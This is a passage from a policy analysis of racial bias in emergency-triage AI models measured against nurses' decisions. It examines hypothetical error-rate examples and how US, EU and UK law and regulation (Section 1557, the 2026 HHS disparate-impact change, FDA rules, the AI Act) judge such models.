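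The assessment of model A depends on what else the developer could build. Suppose one variant would miss 10 White and 12 Black patients, and another would miss 9 of each. Both have smaller gaps than model A, and neither leaves a group worse off than the nurses do. If the developer could not build the second variant, the rule, read literally, would require the hospital to prefer the first to model A, even though the first would miss two more White patients and help nobody.

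The rule should therefore count a smaller gap as an improvement only if the developer achieves it by missing fewer patients in the group that fares worse. The variant that misses 9 patients in each group meets this condition because it catches three more Black patients than model A, though it misses one more White patient. If that variant is reasonably achievable, model A fails.

Less biased versions may sometimes cost little. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes research finding that many tasks have several equally accurate models that make different predictions for the same individuals. A developer could train several and choose one with a small gap. The chosen model will probably look fairer than it is, because the choice depends partly on luck, so the developer should check it again on new cases. How much expense is "reasonable" remains a matter of judgment, and a similar question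 arises in US discrimination law.

The requirement that no group be worse off also needs a margin for chance. If a model were exactly as good as the nurses for each of ten groups, each group would have about an even chance of looking worse off in the data, and the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or more than 99.9%. Hospitals would therefore reject almost every model that was only as good as their nurses unless they allowed a margin, but the margin might keep them from noticing real harm to a small group.

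Model C is the hardest case. It misses fewer patients than the nurses in both groups, but it widens the gap from 6 patients to 10. Muyskens and colleagues would allow it because everyone benefits. That is reasonable for eye screening, if specialists have room for the extra referrals. But in triage, patients compete for the next bed. Model C gives an urgent level to six more White patients and two more Black patients than the nurses do, so the 14 urgent Black patients it still misses may have to wait behind eight more people. Black patients as a group could be missed less often but wait longer. Before concluding that model C leaves no group worse off, a hospital would have to measure patients' waits and outcomes as well as their urgency levels.

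## What law and regulation compare a model against

None of the main US and EU rules on clinical AI uses the bias of the clinicians who now make the decision as the standard a model must meet. US discrimination law compares how a hospital treats different groups of patients. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, often compares a new device with an older one. The EU's AI Act requires developers to look for bias and reduce it, but sets no limit on how much may remain. Evidence that a model is less biased than a hospital's clinicians can help under most of these rules, but is rarely decisive.

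### What US hospitals must do

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health care law, prohibits discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. Nearly every US hospital receives some through Medicare or Medicaid. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added a rule on decision tools, 45 CFR 92.210. The rule's text is in *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (eCFR, 2024), part of the government's online edition of federal regulations.

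Under this rule, a hospital must not discriminate through its use of a "patient care decision support tool". It must also make reasonable, continuing efforts to identify which of its tools use inputs that measure race, sex or another protected trait. It must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools. This checking has been required since May 2025.

The definition of a tool is broad and includes flowcharts used for triage, according to *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* (2024), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The ESI therefore seems to be a tool, and it uses age as an input because its vital-sign limits differ for children and adults. A nurse's own judgment isn't a tool, but Section 1557's general ban on discrimination applies to it. The law therefore prohibits discrimination by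 both nurses and models, and adds a duty to check the tools.

According to McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, the definition excludes tools unrelated to clinical decisions, such as those for patient scheduling or medical coding. A model that assigns triage levels is clearly clinical, but a program that books follow-up appointments probably isn't, even if it gives one group later dates.

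"Reasonable efforts" is a loose standard. Crowell & Moring report that HHS declined to require any particular way of reducing risk. A hospital doesn't have to obtain a model's training data, but HHS expects it to consult the developer or public sources if it has reason to believe that a tool uses race or another protected trait, or should know that the tool could cause discrimination. HHS judges complaints case by case and may consider the hospital's size and resources, whether staff used the tool as its developer intended, what the developer disclosed, and whether the hospital has a process for evaluating tools.

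The rule sets no maximum gap and no benchmark. Comparing a model with its own nurses would give a hospital good evidence that it has an evaluation process. But the duty is to reduce the risk from the tool, so a hospital that knew of a cheap way to halve the model's gap and didn't use it would find it hard to defend its efforts as reasonable just because the nurses' gap was larger. A hospital could also meet the duty without measuring its nurses' gap.

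In *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination compliance*, La Cava (2025) used a simulation to show how hard the rule is to interpret and follow, and proposed a standard guide to putting it into practice. One tool the paper discusses predicts whether an emergency patient will need inpatient care. A hospital using such a tool has to decide for itself whether to check calibration, error rates or something else, and the results of these checks can conflict.

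If HHS finds a violation, it can require the hospital to remedy the effects. A hospital that doesn't comply can ultimately lose its federal funding, and few hospitals could stay open without it.

### What the October 2025 ruling left in place

In *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulations on October 22, 2025. The court held that HHS had exceeded its authority by treating discrimination based on gender identity as a form of sex discrimination.

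The rule on decision tools, 45 CFR 92.210, is still in effect. It isn't on the list of affected provisions that HHS published in the Federal Register (2026). The listed provisions are void only to the extent that they extend the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity, and HHS states that the rest of the regulations remain in force.

The ruling narrows what "sex" covers when HHS applies the rule on tools. HHS can't use the void provisions against a hospital whose triage model treats transgender patients differently, but it can still act if the model disadvantages women. The clause on sexual orientation isn't among the void provisions, so the mental health recommendations that Omar and colleagues found for some LGBTQIA+ patients could still raise a legal question. The eCFR, the online version of the regulations, still included the void text in July 2026.

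### How disparate impact works

Under the legal doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral practice can be unlawful if it burdens one group more without sufficient justification. CHLPI (2025), a health law center at Harvard, gives the example of *CVS v. Doe*. An insurance plan required its members to use mail-order pharmacies instead of ordinary ones. Patients sued, arguing that this disadvantaged people with HIV and so discriminated by disability.

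A difference between groups isn't enough to prove a violation. EducationCounsel (2026), an education policy consultancy, describes the test that applied to organizations receiving federal money. A practice was a violation if it had a significantly worse effect on one racial or ethnic group and either served no legitimate purpose or had a "less discriminatory alternative". This is the legal term for an alternative that would serve the purpose equally well or better with less disparity.

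Suppose someone had used this test to challenge model A from the opening example, which misses 8 in 100 urgent White patients and 12 in 100 urgent Black patients. If enough data confirmed the gap, the hospital could answer that the model serves a legitimate purpose by making triage more accurate, and the case would then depend on the alternatives.

| Alternative to model A | White patients missed | Black patients missed | Total missed | Gap | Less discriminatory alternative? |
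|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the nurses | 10 | 16 | 26 | 6 | No, the gap is larger |
| Model B | 14 | 14 | 28 | 0 | Probably not, it misses eight more patients |
| Fairer version of model A | 9 | 9 | 18 | 0 | Yes, if the hospital could get it |

If the hospital proves that model A is less biased than the nurses, it defeats the argument that it should have kept them. It could still lose if the fairer version was available, because the nurses are only one of the alternatives to model A.

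A model can also pass the disparate-impact test while being more biased than the nurses. Model C misses 4 White patients and 14 Black patients, a gap of 10. The nurses have a smaller gap, but they miss 26 patients in total to model C's 18, so they aren't an equally good alternative. Being less biased than clinicians is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to pass.

The test is closer to the combined rule in the previous section, which requires the least biased version a developer could reasonably achieve. But it is hard for an outsider to use. In US disparate impact cases, the defendant usually has to justify the practice, and the plaintiff then has to identify a better alternative. A patient can't train other versions of a hospital's model to find one, though the developer can do so fairly easily.

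### The 2026 change for race

On July 23, 2026, HHS announced that it was ending disparate-impact liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits discrimination by race, color or national origin in federally funded programs. HHS's old regulation, preserved in eCFR's *Discrimination prohibited*, barred criteria and methods that "have the effect of subjecting individuals to discrimination". *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026), by LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people, lists this clause among those removed. The Department of Justice (2025) had already made a similar change to its own regulations.

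Section 1557's regulations require hospitals to follow the specific prohibitions on racial discrimination in HHS's Title VI regulations, rather than listing every form themselves. When HHS deleted the "effect" clause from the Title VI regulations, it also removed hospitals' corresponding duty under Section 1557.

A patient's lawyer could still argue that the general ban in the Section 1557 regulations covers unjustified effects by itself, since the regulations state that the specific prohibitions don't limit it. HHS is unlikely to accept this, because for race the ban rests on Title VI, which HHS now interprets as prohibiting only intentional discrimination.

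HHS argues that the old clauses went beyond the statute and encouraged organizations to balance their numbers by race to avoid investigation. Paula Stannard, who directs its civil rights office, said HHS would not pressure hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". EducationCounsel objects to a similar argument from the Department of Education, which made the same change that day. It points out that a disparity alone never proved a violation.

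EducationCounsel is right about the test, but the incentive HHS describes could still have existed. A hospital that feared an investigation might have chosen model B, which has no gap, over model A, which has a gap but misses eight fewer patients. The test wouldn't have required that choice, and a hospital with good lawyers would have known this. Removing the test also takes away HHS's main means of requiring a hospital to adopt the fairer version of model A.

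HHS issued the change without first inviting public comment, relying on an exception for matters such as grants, benefits and contracts. A court may still have to decide whether that exception applies.

LeadingAge notes that individuals have been unable to sue over disparate impact under Title VI since the Supreme Court's 2001 decision in *Alexander v. Sandoval*. Federal agencies could still enforce the disparate-impact rule until they removed it.

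The change applies only to Title VI, so HHS's separate regulations on disability and age remain. A hospital whose model missed urgent cases more often among patients with disabilities could face a disparate-impact complaint, while the same gap between Black and White patients would no longer support one under HHS's rules. State laws may be stricter, and the Section 1557 regulations expressly leave them in place.

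HHS will still treat statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. The human baseline is now more useful to a hospital, because if the hospital adopted model A to narrow the nurses' gap, the remaining gap is poor evidence that anyone meant to disadvantage Black patients. US courts also distinguish between choosing a policy because it harms a group and choosing it despite that harm, so a hospital that passed over the fairer version to save money would probably not have shown the intent that Title VI requires.

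### Race as an input and race in the results

A model that rates the same chest pain as less urgent when the patient is recorded as Black treats equal cases differently because of race. Unequal results can also come from a model that does not use race and treats identical inputs alike, if it relies on inaccurate oximeter readings.

After the 2026 change, federal rules apply much more easily to the model that uses race than to the one that relies on the oximeter. For race, a counterfactual audit therefore has more legal weight than an audit of error rates, because it is direct evidence of different treatment, while unequal results now count mainly as indirect evidence of intent.

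Different treatment is also a problem when it favors a disadvantaged group. In the pain audit by Young and Matthews, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids more often to Black patients when the case stated their race. A hospital couldn't defend such a model by showing that its nurses favor White patients, because a White patient's claim to equal treatment doesn't depend on how nurses treat Black patients.

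Intent is harder to establish for a language model than for an older scoring formula. If a formula adds points for race, someone chose to put them there. A language model may change its output in response to the word "Black" without anyone at the hospital intending it or knowing. If the hospital keeps using the model after an audit has revealed the effect, it will have a much harder time calling that use an accident.

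This could give hospitals a reason not to run audits. The continuing duty to identify tools that use protected traits counters that incentive, but its wording suits a formula with a field for race better than a model that reads nurses' free-text notes. Those notes may mention the patient's race, imply it with a name or leave it out.

The duty also depends on a tool's inputs, which aren't always the source of its bias. The care-program model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied didn't use race, but it was biased because it predicted costs. Read literally, the duties to identify tools and reduce their risks wouldn't have applied to that model on account of race, although the general ban on discriminating through tools would still have applied. A hospital could likewise delete race from its triage notes without fixing the oximeter problem.

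The law also affects remedies. A developer might equalize error rates by setting a lower threshold for Black patients, so that the model warned nurses about them sooner, but this would treat patients differently by race. LeadingAge reports that HHS also removed a clause that had let organizations give race special consideration to reach groups they underserved. Buying oximeters that work on every skin tone, or training the model on a better label, would carry much less legal risk than separate thresholds.

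### The FDA's comparison with older devices

Some triage software doesn't go through the FDA. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that gives clinicians recommendations can fall outside the definition of a medical device if the clinicians can independently review the basis for the recommendations and don't rely primarily on them. Emergency triage is a difficult case because a nurse with a full waiting room may not have time for that review.

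Most devices that need FDA permission take a route called 510(k). The manufacturer has to show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, meaning it has the same intended use and is at least as safe and effective.

Comparing a new device with an approved one can preserve a bias. Suppose an approved triage device misses 8% of urgent White patients and 16% of urgent Black patients. A new device with the same error rates could still count as equivalent, even if nurses' miss rates for the two groups differ by only 2 percentage points at many hospitals. Evidence that a new device was less biased than nurses wouldn't establish equivalence, because the comparison has to be with another device.

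Pulse oximeters show how weak subgroup testing can miss a problem. FDA guidance from 2013 recommended testing them on at least ten people, of whom at least two, or 15% if that was more, should have dark skin. Two people are far too few to measure a difference in accuracy. In January 2025, FDA draft guidance recommended at least 150 participants and a direct check for differences by skin tone.

The FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in the same month. It advised manufacturers to test a model on data that represent its intended patients and to report performance for subgroups, such as those defined by sex, age and race. Such results would help an auditor using either standard. But guidance isn't binding, and this draft didn't set a maximum acceptable gap in performance between subgroups.

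For new kinds of device with no older equivalent, the FDA weighs benefits against risks and can consider existing alternatives, so a comparison with current triage would be relevant. The agency also requires human comparisons for some products. For one class of software that helps radiologists detect and diagnose suspicious lesions, the manufacturer must show that radiologists perform better with the software than without it. This sets a human baseline for accuracy, but radiologists could improve overall while the gap between patient groups widened, as happened with primary care physicians in the experiment on skin disease.

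### Model cards in health records

A hospital can't reduce a model's bias if it knows little about the model. HTI-1, a 2024 federal rule, therefore requires companies that supply predictive tools as part of certified electronic health record systems to give users a set of facts about each tool, often called a model card. The card covers what data the developer used, how it tried to make the output fair, and the results of its validity and fairness tests.

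HTI-1 doesn't require good fairness results. A developer could comply by disclosing a gap of 10 points or by reporting that no results were available. The rule contains no comparison with clinicians, though a hospital could use the card to start one.

In December 2025 HHS proposed another rule, HTI-5, which would drop the model-card requirement as part of a broader effort to reduce developers' burden. Supporters can fairly argue that a long form few clinicians read does little for patients, but the staff who choose and test a hospital's tools also use the cards. Without them, a hospital would have the same duty under Section 1557 but less of the information it needs to meet it. HHS might also expect less of the hospital, since what the developer disclosed is one of the factors it may consider.

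### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could harm health, affect fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the patients on whom hospitals will use the system.

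The Act gives no number for an acceptable gap. It requires the risk that remains after mitigation to be "acceptable", so a developer could cite the nurses' bias, but that comparison would probably not be enough on its own. If the developer found an easily fixed error when examining the data, the nurses' larger gap wouldn't make it appropriate to leave the error in place.

EU discrimination law covers health care and prohibits indirect racial discrimination, in which a neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage. Such a practice is lawful only if it has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means. A biased model is hard to defend as necessary when a fairer one works equally well. The EU therefore still has a version of the test that HHS has abandoned for race.

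The Act also covers the people who use the model. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and must help users stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system's output. Hospitals must monitor the systems they use. These duties fit the evidence from trials better than a rule about the model alone would, but the Act doesn't specifically require a hospital to check whether nurses accept advice equally often for each group.

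These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the new dates for high-risk systems are December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The earlier date applies to the uses listed in the Act, including triage. Until then, a European hospital has to rely mainly on discrimination law and the rules for medical devices.

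### A law with a human standard

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a human standard in law. It requires the government to publish safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for British roads to be safer than they would be without such vehicles.

The careful and competent driver is a higher standard than the average driver, because real traffic includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A vehicle could therefore be safer than average and still fall short of it. The requirement about Britain's roads, however, depends on how people actually drive, because it compares the roads with and without the new vehicles.

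A similar law for triage could require a model to match a careful and competent nurse and to improve on current care. This would be a human standard for accuracy, because even a careful nurse can't recognize every hidden heart attack. But the more a law idealizes the human, the closer its standard for bias gets to the ideal. This law would come close, since few people would call a nurse careful and competent if she rated the same chest pain as less urgent because the patient was Black.

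The analogy with driving has limits. A government can compare crashes per mile for automated vehicles and human drivers, allowing for differences in roads and weather, but no similar count exists for bias in triage. The British requirements also concern overall safety and include no test of how vehicles distribute risk between groups. Roads could become safer on average while the vehicles detected some pedestrians less reliably than others.

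### What each standard would require

To adopt either standard for triage models, lawmakers would have to assign work to developers, hospitals and regulators. The table shows one workable version of each standard.

| | Human-baseline standard | Ideal standard |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's evidence | Error rates by group on the same cases that clinicians judge | A counterfactual audit, plus error rates by group checked against patient outcomes |
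| Hospital's evidence | Its own clinicians' error rates by group on those cases | Error rates by group among its own patients, with nurses using the model |
| Regulator's task | Define which clinicians count and how to test them | Define which meaning of fairness applies and how large a margin to allow |
| Pass mark | A smaller gap than the clinicians', with no group worse off | A gap within a fixed margin of zero, with a minimum accuracy for every group |
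| Monitoring | Repeat the comparison when the model or the staff changes | Recheck the model's gap and error rates after each update |
| If the human baseline is unknown | The developer and hospital must measure it before the model can pass | The pass mark stays the same, and the developer must still meet it |

The last row matters most in practice, because few hospitals know how biased their own triage is. If a regulator allows a model whenever nobody has measured the nurses' bias, vendors benefit from not measuring it. If the regulator blocks the model, nurses who are more biased than the model may continue to triage patients.

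The developer and the hospital should have to show how the model compares with the nurses, since they want to use the model and have access to both. But a reliable comparison can need thousands of ratings, which a small hospital can't collect. A regulator could let similar hospitals pool their nurses' ratings in one study and require each hospital to check its own results after adoption. The pooled study would compare the model with an average across hospitals, so local checks would matter most at the hospitals whose nurses are least biased.

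Monitoring under the human-baseline standard also becomes harder once a hospital adopts the model. After a year, nurses have seen thousands of its suggestions, and new staff may never have triaged without it, so their decisions no longer show how they would perform alone. To keep making the comparison, the hospital would have to run some shifts without the model.
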